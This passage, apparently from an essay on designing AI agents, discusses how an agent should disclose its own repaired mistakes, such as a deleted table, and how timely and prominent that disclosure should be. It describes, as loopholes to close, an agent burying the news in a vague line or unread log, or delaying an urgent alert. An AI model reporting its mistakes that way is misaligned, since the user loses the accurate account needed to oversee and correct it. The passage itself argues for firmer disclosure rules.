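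The combination does less to correct errors of timing. An agent that overestimates how well it has repaired a mistake may still save the news for the closing report when it should have sent an alert. Where a delay of a few hours could do great harm, as with the misdirected letter, the designer would have to set the timing as well.

Letting the agent decide how prominently to report the deletion creates a loophole. A line as vague as "one table restored from backup" might satisfy a rule that the agent must mention it. A log entry that nobody opens would inform the user even less. The rule should therefore set a minimum, such as a sentence near the top of the report that names the table and says that the agent deleted it by mistake. The agent could still calculate whether the mistake deserved more than that.

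Some users won't want even this much, and the agent can find out by asking once. Suppose it expects to make and fully repair 100 mistakes next year. Reporting them all would cost the manager $17 of reading time. There is a 30% chance that she wants the reports, in which case each is worth $1 to her. Never telling her is worth nothing, and always telling her is worth 0.3 × $100 − $17 = $13. Asking first costs $5 for the interruption but avoids unwanted reports, so it is worth 0.3 × $83 − $5 = $19.90.

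If she declines the reports, she may still lose what they would have taught her about the agent. A one-line monthly summary could preserve some of that. "I made and repaired nine mistakes in live data this month, up from two" takes ten seconds to read and could prompt her to start reviewing the agent's work again.
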